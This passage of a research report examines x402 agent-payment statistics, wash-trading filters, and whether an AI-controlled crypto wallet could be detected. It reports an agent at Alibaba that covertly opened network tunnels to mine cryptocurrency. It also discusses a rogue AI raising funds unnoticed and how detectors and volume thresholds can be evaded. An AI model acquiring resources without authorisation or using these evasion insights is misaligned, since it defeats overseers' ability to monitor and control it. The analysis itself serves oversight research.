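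Vaughn, writing for Forkast, reports x402's claim of 75.41 million transactions in 30 days. That figure can't be for February, because BeInCrypto cites an Artemis figure of about 57,000 transactions a day for that month, or under 2 million in 30 days. The claim fits November 2025 much better, when Ling and colleagues counted 64.3 million transactions on Base alone and self-payments came to about $23 million. The website was probably still displaying old figures. If so, the drop from $24 million to $3 million comes from comparing different months, and only the drop from $3 million to $1.6 million measures gaming.

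### A filter nobody else can run

Lucas Shin, an analyst at Artemis, designed its filter. Artemis has made only the general idea public. Levine says the filter flags wallets that repeatedly pay themselves or cycle money between addresses, and Vaughn adds that wash trading includes cases where the seller's money returns to the buyer's side. According to the research firm Four Pillars, Artemis keeps revising the rules and withholds the details so that projects can't design payments to evade the filter.

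The tracker x402station (2026) publishes its rules in full, including one that flags any service that claims at least 1,000 calls from no more than two payers. An operator can avoid this flag by paying from a third address.

But, as with Allium's private labels, outsiders can't check the results or tell a change in behaviour from a change in the rules. For example, an article on the site of the exchange MEXC says that Artemis had counted 92 million transactions worth over $335 million by December 2025, and classed 81% of the value as gamed. That would leave about $64 million, more than four times the $15.0 million that Visa and Artemis reported for a longer period. A running total can't shrink, so Artemis must have changed something. It probably changed what it counts as x402, because $335 million is more than six times any raw total in the table above.

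The share of gamed transactions is hard to interpret for the same reason. Four Pillars reports that it averaged 64% from 9 November 2025 to 7 February 2026 and peaked at 90% on one day. Ling and colleagues counted about 107 million payments on Base in November and December, most of them in that period. If 64% of those were gamed, Artemis would have removed 60 million or more. But Coinbase's raw total for the whole period to April exceeds the adjusted total by only about 55 million transactions. The 64% may be an average of daily percentages, which would give a quiet day in January as much weight as a busy one in November. Or Artemis may have relaxed the filter later.

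In a later article, Four Pillars presents a fall in the gamed share from around 90% to between 20% and 30% as evidence of healthier use. The 90% was a one-day peak, so the comparison exaggerates the fall. Some of the fall is surely real, because the November self-payments ended, but only Artemis can know how much came from revised rules.

Public filters keep similar shares of the dollar value. Hodge's three filters keep 49% of the raw value. x402watch's *Wash Report* (2026), which uses published rules with a record of every change, kept 48.9% in early May. Artemis kept about 53% of Allium's figure for February and March. These filters cover different periods and remove partly different sets of payments, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but about half is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of value that passes simple checks for gaming.

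Artemis could make its filter easier to check without helping people evade it. For example, it could publish the addresses it flagged six months earlier, or let an outside researcher test the rules on a sample.

### Following the money

Ling and colleagues are more transparent and promise to release their data and code. They explain that the usual signs of fake trading don't work here. A genuine agent may pay around the clock, at high frequency, and in identical amounts because the seller charges a fixed price. Genuine agents may also receive their money from the same address, because companies that run wallets for many customers fund them that way. The remaining test is whether the money ever reaches someone outside the payer's control.

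To test this, they traced where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it. They grouped addresses that shared an unusual source of funds, leaving out exchanges and other services that fund many unrelated people. They then sorted each payment on Base into one of three classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | The payer pays itself, or no money ever leaves the group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
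| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The recipient is outside any group the researchers found | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

The first two classes contain 85% of the payments. Some internal payments may still reflect real customers, so Ling and colleagues exclude only the fictitious class from their upper limit for independent commerce, which is $20.3 million. Their lower limit of $187,861 includes only unattributed money that reached a service listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The range is very wide, but it is more informative than a single figure from a filter nobody can inspect.

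It also casts doubt on Artemis's 109.6 million adjusted transactions. Ling and colleagues found 20.5 million unattributed payments on Base and at most 49.5 million x402 payments of any kind on Solana. Even if all of those were real, nearly 40 million of Artemis's transactions would have to come from smaller blockchains or from payments that Ling and colleagues class as fictitious or internal. Most of them are probably fictitious or internal, since Polygon was the main other chain and Hodge's total leaves few payments that could have been made there.

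One operator's payments show how the two methods can give different results. On Base, the researchers traced 31.6 million payments from 337 addresses to a hub run by lnpay, which calls its product the AIsa Payment Gateway. The hub received $415,765 and sent 98% of it back to the address that had funded the payers. The operator's net cost was $6,917.

Four Pillars found a similar pattern on Polygon in January 2026. Thirty new wallets appeared on the same day and made 1.93 million payments, nearly all of exactly one cent, to an address belonging to a platform called AISA. Four Pillars counted 2.1 million x402 payments on Polygon in total in that period, and Artemis counted about 2.2 million as real, so Artemis's filter must have passed nearly all of them. Bitquery found that the same address collected the 5.7 million one-cent payments in August, and says the money cycled between a few hundred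 payers and a few dozen recipients.

Four Pillars leaves open whether the January payments were genuine. The pattern on Base makes it more likely that the money was circulating within one operation. Ling and colleagues make no claim about the operator's intent or its off-chain business, and the payments could still reflect real purchases. A platform that sells data to agents might hold its customers' money and record each purchase by moving a cent between its own wallets. But outsiders can't count such payments as purchases by independent customers without evidence that someone received the data.

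Staging payments is cheap because the facilitator usually pays the network fee. Ling and colleagues estimate that facilitators paid about $356,000 in network fees for all 136.7 million payments on Base. Public rankings of services by transaction count give operators a reason to make more payments. The largest facilitator began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, and the number of payments fell sharply that day. Some operators were winding down at about the same time, so the fee may not have caused the whole decline.

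### Software without AI, and AI without x402

Even a genuine x402 payment may come from a scheduled script rather than an AI model, and the ledger doesn't show which. Hodge therefore gives a range for the agents' share, based on two tests of the $25.6 million left after filtering.

The looser test counts an address as an agent if its payments average less than a dollar and vary in size. By this test, agents accounted for 7.5% of spending, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also requires the pattern to last for months and the address to either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller. By this test, the share is 0.6%, or about $150,000 since the launch.

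Both tests assume an agent shops around while a script pays the same price repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that this may miss agents that do only one job. The tests can also count scripts as agents. The busy wallet on Base paid a single address about three times a second for 52 days, at 183,820 different prices. A script buying a service priced by usage would behave the same way. Hodge's filter for bulk flows should remove this wallet, but smaller ones like it could pass the looser test.

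Registers identify few payers. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a tracker of payments between programs, links only 584 of 39,843 paying addresses (1.5%) to a known agent. Registration is voluntary, so the true share of paying addresses run by agents could be much higher.

Timing suggests that people are still closely involved in the purchases that look more genuine. Ling and colleagues measured how strongly each address's payments followed a daily rhythm, where 0 means the same rate at every hour. The median was 0.08 for addresses making fictitious payments, 0.12 for those in internal groups, and 0.79 for customers of advertised services. Software makes these payments, but people probably start many of the tasks while they are working. A script that runs at the same hour every day would also score high, so a high score does not prove that a person was involved.

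The x402 totals also exclude payments that AI agents make in other ways, including card payments, which don't appear on a public blockchain. The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026) reports that Visa expects agents to use cards for purchases such as flights, and stablecoins mainly for payments under a dollar.

On-chain data can also miss small payments made through MPP. Dune explains that an agent can authorise a spending limit once and then make many payments within it without a blockchain transaction for each. An agent that makes 10,000 calls this way might leave only a few transactions on the ledger, so MPP's transaction count can't be compared directly with x402's.

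Some x402 payments are also missing, because the main totals cover only a few blockchains. *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026) reports 8 million payments in one month on the XRP Ledger, which neither Hodge nor Ling and colleagues include. An AI model with a wallet can also send an ordinary USDC transfer or trade on a DEX without using a payment protocol, and no x402 count would include those transactions.

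## How an AI-controlled wallet would appear against this background

### Too small to move the totals

Payments through x402 are far too small to affect the stablecoin totals. Levine found about $1.6 million of adjusted x402 payments in 30 days of early 2026, which is 0.000035% of the $4.6 trillion in raw volume on Visa's dashboard for the latest 30 days. Even if x402 payments had grown a hundredfold in the roughly six months between the two periods, their share would be below 0.004%.

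A wallet that trades is larger relative to its market. One that moves $10 million a month would make up about 0.005% of the roughly $200 billion in monthly stablecoin trading on DEXs. That is an ordinary amount for a program, since the average machine-pattern address on Ethereum-type chains trades slightly more. Adding nearly 600 such wallets would raise the machine share of this trading from 65% to 66%. By comparison, the share fell by about 22 percentage points in June 2025, and rewards for trading probably caused much of that drop.

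Even a serious mistake by an AI agent would not show up in these figures. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone $450,000 worth of tokens instead of the intended $100 tip. The same mistake in stablecoins would have added about 0.00001% to a month's raw volume.

The totals can reveal a wallet that turns its money over very quickly. One market maker produced nearly half of Solana's stablecoin transfers in May 2024, perhaps with only a few million dollars. An AI model running the same strategy would have caused the same jump, and analysts could have traced it to the model's address, but they could not have told from the ledger that an AI model was in control. A month without a jump does not show that there are few AI-controlled wallets, because thousands of ordinary-sized ones could start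 or stop without moving the totals outside their usual range.

### Which side of the filters

If an agent makes more than 1,000 payments in 30 days, it crosses Visa's activity threshold, and Visa excludes its payments from adjusted volume under a rule meant for bots and busy trading wallets. At 14 cents per payment, the average in Visa's x402 figures, an agent would reach 1,000 payments after spending $140. At 0.6 cents, Bitquery's median for Base, it would reach that number after spending $6.

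An agent that makes 30 payments a day at 14 cents spends $126 a month and stays below the limit. Visa would count these payments as organic and probably as retail-sized, although it might class them as dust. The page doesn't give the minimum size.

The $140 figure depends on Visa counting transactions by payer. In x402, the payer only signs, and a facilitator submits the transaction. Ling and colleagues identified 129 facilitator addresses on Base, which each submitted more than 100,000 payments every 30 days on average. If Visa counts by submitter, the threshold could exclude even an agent's first payment. Visa refers to transactions an address has "sent", which could describe either method.

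Filtering by each payer's transaction count would probably keep most x402 payers in adjusted volume but remove most x402 payments. Ling and colleagues found that 73% of paying addresses on Base were active on only one day, while 112 addresses made more than half of all payments.

The table applies the published rules to five hypothetical unlabelled wallets, each controlled by an AI model. Crystal's cut-off of 2,000 trades a month is inferred from its figures.

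| Activity in 30 days | Visa | CEX.io | Crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 payments of 14 cents | Removed | Bot | Not covered |
| 900 payments of 14 cents | Adjusted volume | Organic | Not covered |
| 600 DEX trades of $8,000 | Adjusted volume | Organic | Probably middle tier |
| 3,000 DEX trades of $3,300 | Removed | Bot | Probably machine-pattern |
| One transfer of $12 million | Removed | Bot | Not covered |

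The volume adjustment therefore does not separate human activity from AI activity. Every entry in the table would be the same if a person or a fixed script made the same transfers. An agent that trades through an account at a centralised exchange would not appear as a separate wallet, because the exchange sends coins from its own addresses.

### When most alerts are wrong

A detector designed specifically to find AI-controlled wallets would face a different problem because its targets may be rare. Suppose there are 100 such wallets, and the detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of all other addresses.

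About 4.3 million addresses traded stablecoins on Ethereum-type chains in June 2026. If the detector checked all of them, it would correctly flag 90 of the 100 AI-controlled wallets and wrongly flag about 43,000 other addresses, so only 0.2% of its alerts would be right. If all 100 wallets are among the 7,200 machine-pattern addresses, checking only that group would still catch 90 of them but reduce the false alerts to 71, so 56% of alerts would be right.

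*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* makes the same point about tools that predict violent crime. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) defines the likelihood ratio, LR, as the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. Here it is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. If π is the proportion of addresses that are AI-controlled, then:

share of alerts that are right = (LR × π) / (LR × π + 1 − π)

For half of the alerts to be right, LR must equal the number of other addresses per AI-controlled address, which is 71 in the machine-pattern group and about 43,000 among all traders. Among all traders, a detector that finds 90% of AI-controlled addresses could therefore raise only one false alarm for every 48,000 other addresses.

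The next table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, which uses both error rates of the Ethereum bot detector described earlier.

| Assumption | Alerts that are right, all traders | Alerts that are right, machine-pattern group |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2% | 56% |
| False alarm rate of 0.1% | 2% | 93% |
| False alarm rate of 5% | 0.04% | 20% |
| 1,000 AI-controlled wallets | 2% | 94% |
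| 10 AI-controlled wallets | 0.02% | 11% |
| Only 20 of the 100 are machine-pattern | 0.2% | 20% |
| Detection rate of 77%, false alarm rate of 12% | 0.01% | 8% |

The last row is only an illustration, because that detector separates bots from people, which is probably easier than separating AI models from scripts. Its likelihood ratio is about 6. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* estimates 4.3 for COMPAS, a tool American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. A ratio of 90 is therefore optimistic.

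Narrowing the search also misses wallets outside the machine-pattern group. If only 20 of the 100 wallets are in that group, the detector finds 18 and cannot find the other 80. An agent that only buys data through x402 makes no DEX trades, so it would be missing even from the 4.3 million.

A second, independent test with the same error rates, run on the roughly 43,000 alerts from the full search, would raise the share of alerts that are correct from 0.2% to about 16%. But two tests that use the same transaction history will tend to make the same mistakes. Evidence from outside the blockchain, such as server records, is more likely to be independent.

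Even a correct alert may not be a cause for concern, since most AI-controlled wallets may be doing what their owners want. If one of the 100 were acting without authorisation, at most one of the 161 alerts from the machine-pattern group would matter. A detector's accuracy may also fall over time as operators learn how it works and adapt.

### Does automation hide AI or expose it?

Marino and Juels argue that a rogue AI, one that has escaped human control, could raise money through routine trading that blends in with other blockchain activity, and that observers might not notice it until too late. They base this on pseudonymity, since addresses don't carry names, and give no measurements of the background activity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Juels co-edited, lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers and calls for research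 into which threats are realistic.

The measurements in earlier sections support part of the argument. Programs account for most DEX trading, so a wallet that trades day and night on a dozen venues looks normal. Automation doesn't stand out in x402 payments either, because, as Ling and colleagues point out, the genuine customers are also bots.

Ling and colleagues also tried to classify the 457,400 paying addresses they couldn't link to any operator. Their models, trained on human-labelled examples, flagged 88% of these addresses as behaving like manufactured traffic. The researchers warn that the labels may reflect a stereotype of what fake activity looks like. Even if the models are right, flagging 88% of the addresses does little to narrow a search.

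The opposing argument is that newcomers should be easier to notice because the automated population is small, concentrated and partly labelled. On Solana, 224 addresses carry 58% of stablecoin DEX volume, few enough for a team to review by hand. Curtis identified some of the largest traders, including the market maker Wintermute and Relay.link, a bridge that moved more than $1 billion across 65 venues.

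Concentration mainly makes large new wallets easier to spot. Those 224 addresses each trade at least $110 million a month on average, so a wallet that trades $10 million a month would be small by comparison. New addresses are also common on Ethereum-type chains, where the number of machine-pattern addresses grew by more than 500 a month between early 2025 and its peak, though order splitting may account for part of that growth. A hundred AI-controlled wallets that appeared over several months would hardly stand out.

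The labels are also too incomplete to support this argument. Curtis reports that the largest stablecoin traders on Solana and on Ethereum-type chains are both anonymous. Most of the volume that CEX.io attributes to bots probably comes from unlabelled addresses too. Even a correct label such as "arbitrage bot" doesn't show whether a script or an AI model runs the bot.

The best evidence that automation can expose an operator comes from links between addresses. Ling and colleagues grouped paying addresses by operator, mainly by who had funded them. The three largest operators made more than half of the payments on Base, a share that takes 112 addresses to reach when each is counted separately. Nine facilitator addresses each handled between 3.24% and 3.26% of payments, which is hard to explain unless one operator was dividing its traffic evenly among them. On Solana, one address provided the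 first funds for 57% of the 227,133 payers. Links like these can lead investigators to an operator, but a company that holds wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern, and the links don't show whether an AI model makes the decisions.

Payment timing also helps to identify customers. A randomly chosen customer of an advertised x402 service has an 85% chance of showing a stronger daily rhythm than a randomly chosen address that makes fictitious payments. The chance is 78% against addresses in internal groups, and it would be 50% if timing were useless. Ling and colleagues think the rhythm reflects demand from people. An AI model that acted without waiting for anyone's instructions, the case that worries Marino and Juels, would probably pay at a steady rate around the clock, so this test would group it with the scripts.

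Marino and Juels therefore have the stronger argument for wallets of ordinary size. The wallet's transfers remain public, but heavy automation makes an AI model's behaviour look normal. A concentrated market helps investigators most when they already have a reason to look, such as an unusually large balance or a tip from outside the blockchain.

### Proposals to watch the money

Proposals for monitoring AI agents' finances mostly don't define normal activity. Marino and Juels suggest watching the accounts of known agents and searching other transactions for "signatures" of AI, possibly with existing fraud-detection systems. They don't estimate how many false alarms this would cause.

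The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists "unauthorized resource acquisition" as one of seven warning signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Its examples include gaining access to restricted services and recruiting people to help. The framework's six warning levels run from no observed signs at level 0 to a fundamental failure of control at level 5, so its baseline is zero incidents rather than a normal amount of spending. Using it doesn't require a definition of unusual volume, but someone still has to establish that an acquisition was unauthorized, and a blockchain doesn't record whether it was.

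Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts and rated 12 publicly observable traces that an uncontrolled AI system might leave. They rated only one, continuous activity at an inhuman pace, as low value, because it is easy to mimic. None of the 12 is a blockchain transfer. They favored transcripts that users publish and network traffic sent to the companies that run AI models, and treated financial data, such as unusual computing bills, as supporting evidence.

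That order of priority makes sense because anyone can open a blockchain address for free, but only a few companies can supply the computing that a leading AI model needs. Marino and Juels cite a case at Alibaba in which an agent under development opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to. Such behaviour is more likely to be caught in network and computing records than on the ledger, where mined coins look the same whatever produced them.

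Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, proposes several controls:

- mandatory registration of agent-controlled wallets
- limits on their purposes or on how much they can move
- procedures for flagging unusual activity
- powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations

Denton's plan relies on chokepoints, such as stablecoin issuers and the exchanges where people convert coins into ordinary money, and doesn't give an on-chain baseline for "unusual". The DEX data give some support to the focus on chokepoints. Curtis found that about 15% of the money leaving the busiest bots goes to deposit addresses at four named exchanges, which can ask their customers for identification. The approach is weaker for an agent that earns USDC and spends it directly on computing, since its money doesn't have to reach an exchange.

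A volume limit based on total transfers could also overstate spending. For the operator of the lnpay hub on Base, it would count 60 times the amount actually spent, because nearly all of the money came back.

Issuers have more direct control. Tether and Circle can freeze coins at a particular address, as *StableAML* (2026) explains, but they first have to know which one. *StableAML* builds a dataset for recognising money launderers by their behaviour, using wallets already linked to hacks, phishing, sanctions or freezes. A search found no comparable set of confirmed AI-controlled wallets. Without one, nobody can measure how well a detector finds such wallets.

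Identity rules don't currently fill the gap. A proposed American rule would require stablecoin issuers to check only the customers they serve directly, according to Sanneh's *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (2026). The agencies provisionally rejected a wider duty as unfeasible. An agent that received its USDC from another wallet would therefore fall outside the issuer's checks. *SoK* (2026), a paper on the security of AI agents that handle money, notes that existing identity rules assume a human account holder, so it is unclear who the customer is when an agent controls the wallet. At a hearing on 2 September, members of a House committee questioned Circle about identity controls for software-initiated transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026).

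*How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracks servers that give AI models access to outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The number of these servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This count could give regulators early warning that more agents are able to pay, but it doesn't show how many do or how much money they move.

### Registering agents

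*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks, modelled on banks' identity checks. A firm would record who operates an agent, which model it runs on, which services it may contact, how much it may transfer and how to revoke its authority. The firm would keep monitoring because the agent's model or tools may change.

This compares each agent with its own baseline instead of a market-wide one. If an agent allowed to spend $50 a month spends $500, its operator can notice at once, even though the extra $450 would be too small to notice in any total. The approach is more promising than searching the whole market for unusual behaviour, and the agent's logs could help explain the payment. *SoK* argues that these logs should include the model's reasoning for each transaction. But the checks cover only agents whose operators take part, so they would miss a wallet that an AI system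 opened for itself.

The main public register of AI agents follows ERC-8004, a voluntary standard that launched on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* counted about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file and at least one working service, a total of roughly 12,000 agents, or 7% of all registrations.

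Later counts are higher but no easier to interpret. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) found 386,665 registered identities on 26 networks. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025), since updated with data from the register, describes two ways such counts become inflated. Some people register the same agent from many wallets, perhaps to collect free tokens, and others register many agents from one wallet.

Using the register to estimate the number of AI-controlled wallets could therefore badly mislead an analyst. If the analyst assumed that 386,665 of the 4.3 million trading addresses were AI-controlled, the hypothetical detector's alerts would seem to be right 90% of the time. Only 0.2% of the alerts would be right if the true number were 100.

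A registration is also limited evidence about any single wallet. It can name an address where the agent receives money, and changing that address requires a signature from the new wallet. The signature proves that the signer controls the wallet's key, but not that an AI model decides what to do with the money. The agent may also pay from a different address.

The mandatory registration Denton suggests would make the register more complete but could make unregistered wallets harder to find. Suppose 90 of the 100 AI-controlled wallets registered. The detector would then be looking for 10 wallets among the remaining 7,110 machine-pattern addresses, and only 11% of its alerts would be right, down from 56%. If someone verified the 90 registrations, though, researchers could test a detector on confirmed examples.
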